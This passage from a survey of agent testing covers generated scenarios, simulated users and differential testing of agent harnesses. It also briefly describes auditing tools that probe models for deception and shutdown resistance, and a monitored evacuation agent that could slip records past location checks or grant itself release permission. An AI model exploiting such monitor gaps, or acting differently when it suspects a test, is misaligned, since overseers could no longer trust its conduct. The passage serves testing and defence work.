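| HarnessTester without contract support | 15 | 5 | $64.92 |
| CoverUp and Qodo Cover | 2 | 0 | $21.68 |

HarnessTester has a large lead over the general-purpose tools, but it missed 83% of the bugs, even though Xiong and colleagues told every tool which function or class contained the fault. They also kept only tests that failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no fixed version to filter with, so would probably see a higher rate of false positives than the seven in 50 found here. One of the seven passed an internet address in square brackets to a function that only receives cleaned-up host names.

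Xiong and colleagues then ran HarnessTester on current releases, with 100 target functions in each codebase, and inspected the failures by hand. They found 122 real bugs, of which 88 were previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 69 of the 88, and 64 have a fix or one in progress. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose developers had archived the repository and no longer accepted reports. This is strong evidence that widely used harnesses contain bugs that their own tests miss. Xiong and colleagues do not say how many failures they rejected, so it is unclear how many false alarms a developer would have to read to find each real bug.

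### Properties written by language models

A language model can also write the property and the generator and leave the sampling to a library such as Hypothesis, the Python counterpart of QuickCheck. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well this works, but all three tested general software, so their results apply to agent harnesses only by analogy.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that reads a Python module, proposes properties, tests them and reports the failures it classifies as real bugs. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The agent produced 984 reports on 100 packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% a model scored highest, and judged 56% of the 50 to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. At that rate, a valid bug costs about $10 in model fees.

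One of the reports concerned a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, that sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should. The maintainers accepted a patch. Another concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter and sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. It was reasonable to test that the date is always a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that the behavior was intended because the function supports different calendars.

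These results don't show how many bugs the agent missed. Jing and colleagues could measure this because they planted 365 bugs themselves in 40 Python libraries. Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, 83% on average, and the weakest found 42%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% when the prompt told it to use Hypothesis and test the whole documented specification. When the prompt simply asked for a failing test, it usually stopped after the first bug and found only 39%.

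Naziri and colleagues ran the agent from Maaz's team, with a newer model, on ten programs that included databases, compilers and job schedulers. Maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs and rejected only three of the 180 reports, but an automatic filter and a human check had already screened those reports. In a separate sample of 30 raw failures, nine were real bugs. The agent also sometimes found a bug but omitted the inputs that triggered it from the final test, so keeping the tests without the agent's written reports would lose some bugs.

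The main obstacle to using this method on harnesses may be where the properties come from. Documentation stated the property in 78% of the tests that Naziri and colleagues examined. For the two programs that serve language models, which are probably the closest of the ten to agent software, the figure was 56%, and another 38% of the properties came from code. A property taken from code may treat a fault as intended behavior, which is the usual risk with model-written tests. Harness developers could reduce this risk by writing down their invariants before asking a model to test them.

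## Generating tasks, users and tools with language models

HarnessTester and the property tests check the program around the model. A test of the whole agent runs it with a real model on a task. This requires a user who makes a request, business records that contain whatever the request concerns, tools that return believable results, and a description of what a correct agent would do. Language models can now generate all of these from material that developers already have, such as a policy, a list of features or the definitions of the agent's tools.

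### A refund scenario, stage by stage

An imaginary online shop has an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop's policy allows a refund only if the order has arrived and the customer asks within 30 days of delivery.

The generator first turns the policy into specific cases. There are at least three: the order arrived recently, it arrived too long ago, or it has not arrived yet. Suppose the generator picks the late request. A common template from software testing, Given–When–Then, records it like this:

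- Given: the order arrived more than 30 days ago.
- When: the customer asks for a refund.
- Then: the agent must not issue one.

The generator then creates the starting state. It sets the test's clock to 15 March 2026 and picks order 4417, a kettle that arrived 31 days earlier, on 12 February. An order one day past the limit makes a harder test than one a year past it, because an agent that counts days badly will get it wrong.

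The tools then need results to return. If the order tool reads from a test database, it will find the kettle's record there. If there is no database, a language model has to write the result, including the delivery date.

A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions contain the customer's identity, the order number, the goal and any facts the customer would know. They can also specify how the customer behaves, such as insisting that the kettle came "about three weeks ago". This simulated user answers whatever the agent asks, so two runs of the same scenario can differ.

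The generator also sets the expected outcome before the run starts. In this example, the agent must not call the refund tool for order 4417, the order's record must stay the same, and the reply must explain that the refund period has ended. A program can check the first two conditions, but a person or another model has to read the reply to check the third.

Before the test runs, something must check that the necessary data exist. The order's record needs a delivery date, the order must belong to this customer, and the agent needs a way to look up today's date. Without a delivery date, no agent could apply the 30-day rule, so a failure would not indicate a fault in the agent.

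*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refund scenario that failed this check. The customer asks for the refund status of all returned orders. One tool lists a customer's orders but can't filter for returned ones, and another gives the status of a return but needs an order number. The model that wrote the expected answer called the second tool with four order numbers that neither the customer nor any tool had supplied. Naik and colleagues rejected the scenario as unsolvable. The expected answer was wrong, but calling the scenario unsolvable may be too strict, since an agent could list every order and check each one.

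In *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a second model checks for such gaps. In one case, the first model had written a task in which an email agent must send a colleague the third-quarter projections. No projections existed, so the second model added a step to create them.

### AgenTest: mining the rules

A generator can only test the rules it has, and an agent's developers rarely write them all down. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. Its instructions require it to identify the user, and the tool requires a reservation number, but nothing requires the reservation to belong to that user.

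AgenTest collects rules from three sources. A language model first extracts rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) and supports each one with a quotation. AgenTest then checks the unquoted passages for missed rules. The model also reads the tool definitions for limits on arguments and for calls that must come before others. Finally, it proposes rules that a business of this kind would normally have, such as allowing customers to change only their own reservations.

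For every limit, status or condition in a proposed rule, the model must point to the database field, sentence or tool parameter that defines it, and code checks that this source exists. A rule requiring all passengers to be eligible for their flight is rejected, because the airline's records don't define eligibility.

Many rules allow an action under any one of several conditions. AgenTest writes the whole condition as

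*C* = *C*₁ ∨ *C*₂ ∨ … ∨ *C*ₙ,

where ∨ means "or". Each alternative gives one scenario in which the action is allowed. The action is forbidden only if every alternative fails:

¬*C* = ¬*C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*C*ₙ.

The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the reservation is in business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. A test that expects a refusal must rule out all four conditions, because a customer can still cancel an older booking if, for example, it is in business class. AgenTest therefore derives four permitted scenarios and two forbidden ones, one without insurance and one with insurance that does not cover the reason.

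Quan and colleagues applied AgenTest to three customer-service agents from a public benchmark called τ²-bench, one each for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It mined 483 rules, kept 369 after removing duplicates and repairing gaps, and split these into 551 specifications. Human annotators judged 88% of the specifications correct. All of those from tool definitions were correct, compared with 91% of those from system prompts and 81% of those from the model's general knowledge.

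### Bringing about the conditions of a rule

To set up a test, AgenTest translates each condition about the records into a table, a field and a value, such as an order whose status is "delivered", and code checks that all three exist. AgenTest then searches the test database for a matching record and alters a record to match if it finds none. For an ownership rule, it pairs the record with a different customer. Facts that only the customer knows, such as the reason for cancelling, go into the simulated user's instructions. AgenTest also replays a correct sequence of tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment and drops the test if the sequence fails.

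This produced working tests for 504 of the 551 specifications. Of the other 47, 26 were incorrect to begin with and 21 needed a state that the database cannot represent.

A simulated customer who just states a request and answers questions rarely exposes a fault in the agent, so Quan and colleagues wrote 67 strategies for the customer to use. For example, the customer might agree before the agent has listed the details, say something false, or wait to be asked before mentioning the item that exceeds a limit.

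The strategies made a large difference. On agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one plain run of each test found six bugs, while the full method, which adds two runs that use strategies, found 89. The full method had three times as many runs, but the share of runs that exposed a bug also rose, from 1.2% to 7.7%. AgenTest records which strategies have worked and chooses them more often, but this helped only a little, since choosing strategies at random found 84 bugs.

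### The bugs and the verdicts

Quan and colleagues counted one bug for each specification that an agent violated, no matter how many runs violated it. They compared AgenTest with the benchmark's handwritten tasks and with two other generators, IntellAgent and MANTRA. The last column of the table covers only the agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Approach | Bugs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Bugs, Qwen-3.8-Flash | Reported violations that reviewers confirmed |
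|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTest | 89 | 121 | 161 of 195 |
| IntellAgent (airline and shop only) | 20 | 41 | 93 of 200 |
| MANTRA | 6 | 12 | 16 of 281 |
| τ²-bench tasks | 5 | 8 | 7 of 28 |

Counting by specification favors AgenTest, because the specifications are its own. But every confirmed violation that the other approaches found matched one of these specifications, and AgenTest also needed the fewest runs per bug.

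The most common fault was a tool call with an invalid or unsupported argument. In nine or ten cases, depending on the model, the agent acted on another customer's data, a fault that none of the other approaches revealed. About 60% of the runs with a bug could not be recognised from the final state of the database. Some left the database unchanged, and others, like the run involving the bag on Bob's reservation, left records that a correct run could also have produced.

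On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 of the 89 bugs break rules that appear in neither the system prompt nor the tool definitions, as do 44 of the 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Quan and colleagues call these bugs defects of the agent as a whole, which the developer may have to fix in the prompt or the tools. Few people would dispute this in the case of Alice and Bob. In other cases, the developer would first have to decide whether the business really has the rule, because about one in five of the specifications from general knowledge was wrong.

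Reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that AgenTest reported, a precision of 82.6%. They confirmed 142 of 157 in the runs with strategies, but only 19 of 38 in the plain runs. Over all 1,512 runs, AgenTest's verdict agreed with the reviewers' in 1,476. The reviewers also wrote the study, which is a reason for some caution. However, code alone decided 492 of the 579 checks in the plain tests, so most verdicts did not depend on how reliably a model judges.

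### SpecOps, Agent Seer and Guardian Agent Bench

Three other systems start from different material and rely on different people or models to check the outcome. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) uses only tool definitions in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to agents.

| System | Starts from | Generates | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
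| SpecOps | a list of features | a task, the files or emails it needs, and a bug report | people label the reported bugs | 164 real bugs, 15 false alarms and 26 missed bugs in 99 tests |
| Agent Seer | tool definitions | 337 scenarios with invented tool results | a language model scores the scenarios | an average score of 0.911 out of 1 for the tool calls |
| Guardian Agent Bench | an agent's instructions and tools | 580 scenarios with invented tool results | automatic checks, then at least two people per scenario | the best agent scored 74.8% overall |

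SpecOps tests finished products in real applications, operating the products with a keyboard and mouse and recording the screen. In one test, Open Interpreter, an agent that works on the user's own computer, was told to back up the current folder, but it looked in the home folder and reported that the files did not exist. In another, ProxyAI, a commercial web agent, signed an email with the placeholder "[your name]".

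Ahmed and colleagues give the stages of testing to separate models, partly because a general-purpose agent loses track of its role. When they tried AutoGPT for comparison, it responded to Open Interpreter's error by starting to make the backup itself. SpecOps costs about $0.73 per test. The count of 26 missed bugs includes only those that people could see in the recorded runs, so it excludes any fault that the 99 tests never triggered.

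Agent Seer's score of 0.911 is a language model's average rating of how correct the tool calls in the generated scenarios were. Karumuri and colleagues did not test any agents, and there was no human evaluation. The generator and the judge both came from Google, but a judge from Alibaba gave almost the same average for tool calls. It gave noticeably lower scores for whether the conversations made sense.

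For Guardian Agent Bench, Naik and colleagues kept only the scenarios that both annotators approved and revised the generator's prompts over three rounds of rejections. They also made 182 of the scenarios harder by altering a tool's result. In one, the order tool returns three orders but gives the total as five, and the agent has to point out the discrepancy without inventing the missing two. Scores fell as tasks grew longer, with Claude Opus 4.5 averaging 82.3% on scenarios with one round of tool calls and 51.2% on those with seven.

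### Auditing a model's dispositions

Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, use the same method to study how a model tends to behave rather than whether a feature works. The behaviour might be deception, flattery or resistance to being shut down. In Petri, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tool results and steers the conversation towards the behaviour, and a judge model scores the transcript. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour and generates many different situations to estimate how often and how strongly that behaviour appears.

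The parts correspond closely to those of the refund scenario, except for the expected outcome. A program can check the database to see whether the agent refunded order 4417, but it can't check for flattery that way, so the verdict depends on the judge's reading of the conversation. Invented tool results also matter more here, because an implausible one may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

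### Expected answers written by a model

A correct agent can fail a test if a model writes the expected answer and gets it wrong. Of the 66 incorrect specifications in AgenTest, 30 had no support in their source, including a rule against delivering to post-office boxes. Another 19 contradicted the documentation. One of these forbade duplicate items in an exchange, which the tool explicitly allows, so an agent that followed the documentation would have violated the specification. The remaining 17 left out a condition.

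Agent Seer's scenarios for Git, a version-control program, contain three calls to real Git commands that were not among the tools supplied. An agent would fail these scenarios because it could not make the expected calls. Such calls are rare, at three in 893, and a program can easily catch them by comparing each name with the list of tools. Wrong argument values are much more common and harder to catch. The judge gave full marks for arguments to only 42% of Agent Seer's records.

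A related problem is an expected answer that is correct but too narrow. An agent can find an email by searching or by scrolling, and a test that accepts only one of these will wrongly fail an agent that does the other. Ahmed and colleagues use their second model to check for this. Naik and colleagues instead discard every scenario with several equally good solutions. This makes scoring more reliable, but the test then leaves out such scenarios, which are a normal part of an agent's work.

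Executable checks can show that a tool, field or record exists and that at least one correct sequence of calls works, but not that the shop wants to refuse a refund on day 31. Somebody who knows the business has to confirm that, and doing so once for each rule is probably easier than doing so for every scenario derived from it.

### Tools that contradict one another

Agent Seer writes each invented tool result separately, and Karumuri and colleagues acknowledge that identifiers may therefore not match from one call to the next. In the refund scenario, the first tool might list order 4417 and the second return the details of order 7120. A careful agent would stop and query the mismatch, but the test would mark the agent wrong because nobody had planned for it to notice. Guardian Agent Bench plants similar discrepancies on purpose.

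Karumuri and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of the values used so far. Guardian Agent Bench stores a result for each combination of arguments, so identical calls return the same result. But if the agent issues a refund and then looks up the order again, the lookup should show the changed order, and the stored result is out of date.

A test database solves this because every tool reads and writes the same records. AgenTest depends on one, so the developer must supply an environment that has a known data structure and can be reset after each run. Building that for a large business system takes considerable work.

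Testing with real applications avoids invented results but restricts what a tester can set up. Ahmed and colleagues could add emails to a Gmail account only by sending new ones from a single domain. They could not backdate a message, so a scenario about an email from last month would have to change.

### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user may be more patient or more consistent than a real one. It may also be better informed, because the model that plays the user often has access to information that a person would first have to look for.

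*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE; Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that offer help without being asked, and it confines the simulated user to the screens of a phone. To send a message, the user must open the app, find the conversation and open it, while the assistant can call the function directly. When an email arrives, the user sees only a shortened notification, but the assistant receives the full text. If the assistant immediately offers to schedule a meeting, the user may ignore the offer and read the email first. This shows that the offer came too early, which a test could not show if the simulated user knew everything at once.

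The PARE team checked all 143 scenarios by hand. The paper concedes that the simulated user does not get tired, have moods or do several things at once, and does not reflect differences in how much people trust an assistant. It also reports that assistants kept the same ranking when a different model played the user. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one model's quirks, but all the models could differ from people in the same way.

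Another approach is to vary the simulated user's behaviour deliberately. *Neo* (Wang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from eBay for testing a chatbot that answers sellers' financial questions. Each user turn has an intent, a tone on a scale from −10 (angry) to +10 (pleased), and a relation to what came before, with probabilities set by the tester. For example, the user jumps between topics if the chance of a follow-up question is 0.2, but mostly stays with one topic if it is 0.7. The conversations resemble real ones only if the probabilities match how real users behave, so Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting them after launch using records of actual conversations.

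AgenTest's simulated user mentioned the necessary facts and made the request, as the tests required, in 1,503 of 1,512 runs. This measures how well the simulator follows instructions, not how closely it resembles a customer. Simulated users do not always follow instructions. IntellAgent's sometimes included its own reasoning in a message, which revealed the purpose of the test, so Quan and colleagues had to exclude those conversations.

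To measure the difference between simulated users and people directly, a tester could give both the same tasks and compare how often and in what way the agent fails. The difference matters less for finding faults than for estimating how often customers would meet them. If a simulated customer gets the agent to charge Bob's card, the fault is real as long as a person could have sent the same messages. But the share of AgenTest's runs that exposed a bug, 7.7%, is not an estimate of how often real customers would meet one, because the strategies were designed to cause trouble and nobody knows how often customers behave that way.

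### Many scenarios, few situations

A generator can produce an enormous number of scenarios that test almost the same thing. Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of different sessions that Neo can create in *n* turns:

*N* = *n*! × (|*I*| × |*T*|)ⁿ,

where |*I*| is the number of intents and |*T*| the number of tones. With four intents, 21 tones and five turns, this comes to about 500 billion. But a customer whose anger is at −7 is unlikely to reveal a different fault from one at −6, so the figure says little about how much of the agent's behaviour the sessions would test.

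Many of IntellAgent's conversations exposed the same bugs. Reviewers confirmed violations in 93 of its conversations with the DeepSeek agents, and in 70 of these the agent broke the same rule, which forbids it to state information that neither the user nor a tool has provided. On average, 5.8 conversations exposed each bug IntellAgent found, compared with 1.3 runs for each bug AgenTest found.

As one remedy, Naik and colleagues show the generator its earlier ideas and ask for something different. Counting what the scenarios cover is safer. Agent Seer's scenarios used every tool in six of its seven tool sets but only 36 of the 64 tools for Adobe Illustrator, a gap that the number of scenarios would not have revealed. AgenTest goes further by giving each specification its own test.

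The three other approaches together found 20 bugs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 25 on Qwen-3.8-Flash that AgenTest missed, although it had tested the same specifications. Most of these bugs appeared in longer tasks with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation in the same conversation. An agent may correctly refuse a late refund when that is the customer's only request, but wrongly grant it halfway through a conversation about two other orders. Quan and colleagues propose combining specifications that involve the same tools. This would test such cases but make it harder to tell which rule caused a failure.

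## Running a reference implementation on the same scenarios

A shadow reference computes everything the chat interface should show for each generated stream of events, whereas an invariant checks only one aspect of it. The tester investigates any difference between the reference's output and the software's.

### What counts as a reference

Suppose that a scenario has the starting state *s* and the events *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ. Let *f* give what the software shows after the first *k* events, let *g* give what the reference shows, and let *N* be normalisation, the step that removes irrelevant differences. The two programs diverge at step *k* if

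*N*(*f*(*s*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ)) ≠ *N*(*g*(*s*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ)),

and the first divergence is at the smallest such *k*.

In a test of an agent's harness, the software and the reference implementation receive the same scripted model replies. Only the software runs the tools, and the reference receives the results, because running a tool again might, for example, issue the same refund twice. If the reference requests a tool call that the software never made, there is no result to give it, so the comparison has to stop there and report the difference.

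A simplified model leaves out whatever doesn't affect the right answer, such as speed, storage and background work. The list of keys and values that exposed the faults in LevelDB was one such model. Models are quick to write and easy to check by eye, but they cover only part of the software's behaviour and may allow sequences of events that never happen in the real system. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) therefore treats a failure found in a model as only a candidate test. It then tries to reproduce the failure in the real tool by delaying an actual request, such as a file write or a Git command, without changing its contents.

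An independently written implementation is a complete program that other people wrote from the same specification, such as a second web server. It covers far more than a model and takes little work to use if it already exists. But it has its own faults, so a divergence doesn't show which program is wrong. Few agent harnesses share a specification, so this approach probably suits the parts that follow a published standard, such as the Model Context Protocol. An earlier version of the same software can also act as a reference, but comparing against it shows whether behavior has changed, not whether it meets the specification.

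A monitor can check an agent's tool calls on a shadow copy of the world's state, though such a copy is not a reference. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) places a monitor of this kind between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor applies it to a copy of the records, permissions and locations that it tracks, checks the rules and undoes the change. The call then takes effect only if the rules permit it.

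In 400 simulated missions, a simple planner that did not know the rules broke them 77% of the time without the monitor and never with it. The planner delivered the casualty's record in 85% of the monitored missions, and in the other 60 no permitted destination was within reach. But the monitor contains only one implementation of the rules, so if its code gets a rule wrong, it applies the wrong rule to the copy and acts on the result.

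### The comparison procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give both programs the same starting state, events, clock and random numbers.
2. Read the result from both programs after each event.
3. Normalise the results.
4. Compare them and stop at the first divergence.
5. Shrink the scenario for as long as the same divergence remains.

The result should come from the program's actual state, not from its report of success. In *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, the test reads the state without going through the tool's wrapper, so a wrapper that reports a failed write as a success doesn't affect the result.

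Most irrelevant differences involve times and identifiers. The tester can remove differences in time by replacing each time with the event's position in the sequence. This also helps when clocks are too coarse. In an early trial of the retry tests, the clock Python used on Windows could not reliably separate events, so the researchers numbered them instead. The normaliser in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* likewise gives each event in an agent's log the next whole number. When one event produces several records, the normaliser computes the extra records' identifiers by a fixed rule, so the same log always yields the same identifiers.

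Programs may also receive the same content in different pieces. One model provider sends a tool call whole, while another sends its arguments bit by bit. *Metis* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' access to tools. The system's adapter collects the pieces into complete blocks and keeps the blocks in order, so two harnesses that receive the same reply in different pieces produce the same normalised result.

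Normalisation can hide faults as well as noise. If it removed duplicate messages, an interface that showed every message twice would match the reference. Renaming identifiers can also hide faults. Suppose the normaliser renames the first session in each result "session 1". If the software puts a message in session B and the reference puts it in session A, the message appears in "session 1" in both results, and the comparison misses the fault. The tester should therefore rename only the identifiers that the programs invent, and keep those that come with the scenario. It also helps to record what the normaliser ignores. The normaliser in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* lists every event type it has not classified, so that a person can check whether any conceals an outside action.

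Comparing the software with the reference after each event catches faults that later events cover up. An old snapshot might mark a finished task as running until the next update corrects it, and a comparison at the end would miss this. A reference that needs all the events at once can still provide intermediate answers if the tester runs it on the first event, then the first two, and so on. But some intermediate differences are legitimate. If the interface is allowed to hold back an event until a missing one arrives, the comparison should wait too.

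Differences after the first divergence often have the same cause, so stopping the comparison there saves the tester from investigating one fault many times. Shrinking the scenario must preserve that particular divergence, because a smaller scenario that produces a different one may be exposing a different fault.

### A repeated text fragment

For one reply in the chat interface, a reference can be as short as this:

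```python
def reference(events):
    seen = set()
    text = ""
    for event in events:
        if event.kind == "fragment" and event.id not in seen:
            seen.add(event.id)
            text += event.text
    return text
```

The software under test is the mutant from Xu and Tao that lacks event deduplication. It discards a fragment only if the fragment has a sequence number that the interface has already passed. The generator produces a stream of five events in which the fragments have no sequence numbers.

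| Step | Event | Reference | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent starts running | (empty) | (empty) |
| 2 | fragment "Hel", identifier 7 | Hel | Hel |
| 3 | fragment "Hel", identifier 7 again | Hel | HelHel |
| 4 | fragment "lo", identifier 8 | Hello | HelHello |
| 5 | the agent finishes | Hello | HelHello |

The comparison stops at step 3. The text is still wrong at steps 4 and 5, but only because of the earlier error. Shrinking removes events 1, 4 and 5, since the divergence remains without them. Removing either copy of "Hel" makes the divergence disappear, so the final scenario consists of those two events. The tester can keep it as a fixture.

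The invariant that a repeated event changes nothing would also have caught this fault, but the reference catches faults that the invariant misses. An interface that never displays anything diverges from the reference at step 2. An interface that drops the last letter of every fragment does too, even if the tester never thought of that fault.

The reference also has limits. Suppose fragments arrive out of order, "lo" before "Hel", and the specification requires arranging them by sequence number. Correct software would show "Hello", but this reference would show "loHel". The tester could add ordering to the reference or use the reference only for streams that arrive in order. Each added feature makes the reference more like the software and creates more opportunities for error. If the reference's author had also forgotten to check identifiers, both programs would show "HelHel" and the comparison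 would miss the bug.

### From compilers to access rules

The procedure is older than the term "differential testing". *An Effective Test Strategy*, a 1985 report from the Xerox research centre PARC, combines random test sequences with comparison against a simulation and the ability to repeat a sequence exactly. Repeating a sequence lets the tester isolate a bug by "binary chop", halving the sequence until only the cause is left. In every case reported, building the tests took much less time than designing and writing the program.

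Compilers suit the method well because several usually exist for the same language. By 1998, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation had spent several years testing C compilers with computer-generated programs. They treated any crash, endless loop or difference in results as a possible bug. They found it harder to persuade developers to use the tool than to build it, partly because a team with a long list of known bugs doesn't welcome a tool that finds more.

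Csmith, a random C program generator published in 2011, led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. It avoids programs whose meaning the C standard leaves open, because two correct compilers may treat them differently. Almost every divergence is therefore worth investigating, but developers can only build such a generator if they can identify what the specification leaves open.

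Amazon has used simplified models, rather than competing products, as reference implementations. For its storage service, S3, engineers wrote small models of a storage component and compared the real component with them on random sequences of operations. They reported in 2021 that their checks, which included these comparisons, had kept 16 bugs out of production. For Cedar, its language for access rules, Amazon has a model written in Lean, a language that also lets engineers prove statements about the model. The developers report that comparing the production code with this model on random inputs, together with property tests, revealed 21 bugs. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) presents Cedar as a good example of a precise specification for access control, but points out that Cedar policies do not naturally express other rules for agents, such as when a model should refuse a request.

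### An evacuation agent tested both ways

Kekatos and colleagues used generated scenarios and outside references on the same agent software, and each method found a different fault. Their agent helps plan medical evacuations by choosing landing zones, requesting permission to launch and sharing casualty records with other facilities. A monitor checks where aircraft and records may go, which permissions must already exist, how recent those permissions must be, and what documents say.

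An agent can break these rules through a series of steps that each look acceptable. In one example, the agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then changes the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition. The violation occurs when the aircraft crosses the line, and the monitor can detect it only by combining the location, the earlier marking and the note.

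The handwritten suite contained nine attacks and nine legitimate missions, with 65 tool calls altogether. In its stricter setting, the monitor stopped every attack and refused nothing in the legitimate missions. With only one of the three kinds of rule switched on, seven of the nine attacks succeeded.

Kekatos and colleagues then generated 400 scenarios around seven of these designs. The generator varied distances, available communication channels and permission times, and inserted harmless calls at random points. It placed some launches just before a deadline and others just after. Each legitimate scenario differed from an attack only in the one detail that made it legitimate, so the generator could assign the right verdict without a reference implementation.

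Running the reference implementation on the same scenarios immediately exposed a fault in how the monitor looked up permissions. An agent needed permission either to share a record directly with a partner or to open a channel through which the record might travel. The monitor looked up permission for direct sharing under the partner's name, but for a channel it looked under the wider group of systems that the destination belonged to. It therefore failed to find valid permissions for channels and refused all 33 legitimate cases that opened one.

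The handwritten suite could not expose this fault because its attack opened a channel without any permission, so both permission lookups failed and the refusal was correct. A test had to grant permission first and then open the channel. Kekatos and colleagues changed both lookups to use the specific destination. The monitor then gave the right verdict in all 400 scenarios, although the confidence intervals still allow error rates of up to about 2%.

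As their outside reference, Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules about past events and time limits. They call their own code for these rules a "reference monitor", but in this comparison it is the software under test. They exported the eighteen handwritten missions as 32 points in time and translated four rules into six formulas. One formula detects a launch for an urgent casualty with no casualty report in the previous hour. Their monitor and MonPoly reported violations at the same six of the 32 points.

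This is useful evidence that the code applies those rules correctly on those missions. The evidence is weaker for two of the formulas, which check for a missing clearance and a missing launch permission, because no mission omitted either. A second set of missions, about military supplies, gave the same result, but Kekatos and colleagues had built it to mirror the first.

They also tried DejaVu, another existing engine, whose basic language cannot express time limits. They gave it the rules without those limits, and it reported five of the six violations. In the sixth case, every permission was in place but the launch came too late, so DejaVu correctly reported no violation of the rules it had been given. They had no outside check for the location rules, because no single formula in MonPoly's language can express, for networks of any size, whether a record could reach a forbidden system through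 a chain of open channels.

The work with DejaVu also exposed a fault in the export, which had misplaced events. Such mistakes are easy to miss. One tool call may change several facts at once, and an export that gives each fact its own point in time makes the call appear to last longer than it did. A permission could then seem to have expired when it had not. Kekatos and colleagues corrected the export before producing their final results.

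When Kekatos and colleagues repaired the permission lookup, the agreement with MonPoly did not change, because MonPoly had read only the handwritten missions, which never triggered that fault. They do not report running the generated scenarios through MonPoly, which would have combined the two methods more fully.

Both methods missed two other problems. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without passing the location check. An audit, a test that reordered calls, and a live run in which the agent found the gap by accident exposed this problem. The agent could also grant itself permission to release a record. A second engine with the same rule would have accepted this, because the rule checked only whether a permission existed, not who had issued it.

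### A reference does not choose the inputs

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measures how much a reference implementation helps when a coding agent writes the tests. The benchmark contains 165 open-source command-line programs, each with a detailed specification and a set of mutants that each violate one requirement. The agent writes a test suite from the specification, and a test is valid if the original program passes it.

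When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the specification, 94.4% of its tests were valid, and its suites killed 37.7% of the mutants. When it could also run the original program, 98.4% of its tests were valid, but the mutation score rose only to 38.1%. The reference helped it predict the right output, but the inputs it chose still missed most of the faults. Claude Opus 5 had the highest mutation score of the six models, at 55.5% without the reference.

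One mutant of a code-search program ignored the second file when given two to search. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two and found it. A reference implementation would have produced the correct output for two files, but only if a test included two files. A reference therefore works best with a generator that covers many combinations.

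### Ranking the divergences

Combining generated scenarios with reference implementations can produce more divergences than anyone has time to read. *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests implementations of Internet protocols. A language model extracts rules from the written standard and creates inputs that barely satisfy or barely break each rule. The system runs every input on several implementations and records a divergence if any two outputs differ. It recorded 1,059 divergences across five protocols and 38 implementations.

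| Protocol | Tests | Divergences | Left after scoring | Left after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMTP (email) | 630 | 526 | 84 | 54 |
| DNS (Internet names) | 213 | 156 | 28 | 23 |
| BGP (routes between networks) | 98 | 64 | 25 | 20 |
| HTTP (web pages) | 757 | 297 | 75 | 42 |
| QUIC (encrypted connections) | 328 | 16 | 6 | 5 |

The email servers disagreed on more than four-fifths of the tests, probably in part because of how CornerCase compares responses. For email, it compares three-digit response codes, so two servers that reject the same command with different codes count as a divergence. For QUIC, it records only whether the connection succeeds, and just 5% of the tests diverged. A coarser comparison leaves fewer divergences to review, but it can miss real faults.

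A language model then scores each divergence from 0, very unlikely to be a bug, to 10, almost certainly one. Singha and colleagues prompt it to consider whether an implementation probably breaks the standard, whether the standard allows both behaviours, and whether a setting could explain the difference. They usually keep divergences that score 8 or more, and lower the threshold when a protocol has few divergences. They group the remaining divergences by the rule tested and by whether the input was barely valid or barely invalid. A person can then start with the highest-scoring divergence in each group.

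During this final check, Singha and colleagues discarded differences that came from settings, reasonable design choices or standards that permit several behaviours. They filed 42 reports, some of which combined related divergences. Maintainers have acknowledged 26 as bugs and fixed 18. One of these bugs was in the email server Mailpit, which let a client start a second message before finishing the first. The standard forbids this, and most of the other servers returned an error or closed the connection.

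These results show that the ranking leads to real bugs, but not how many it misses. Scoring removed 841 of the 1,059 divergences, and Singha and colleagues do not report checking a sample of those removed. A vote among the implementations could not safely replace reading the standard, because implementations can share a fault. Three of the ten DNS servers in the study, including the widely used BIND, shared one of the reported faults, though their developers have not yet confirmed it.

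### Finding the cause

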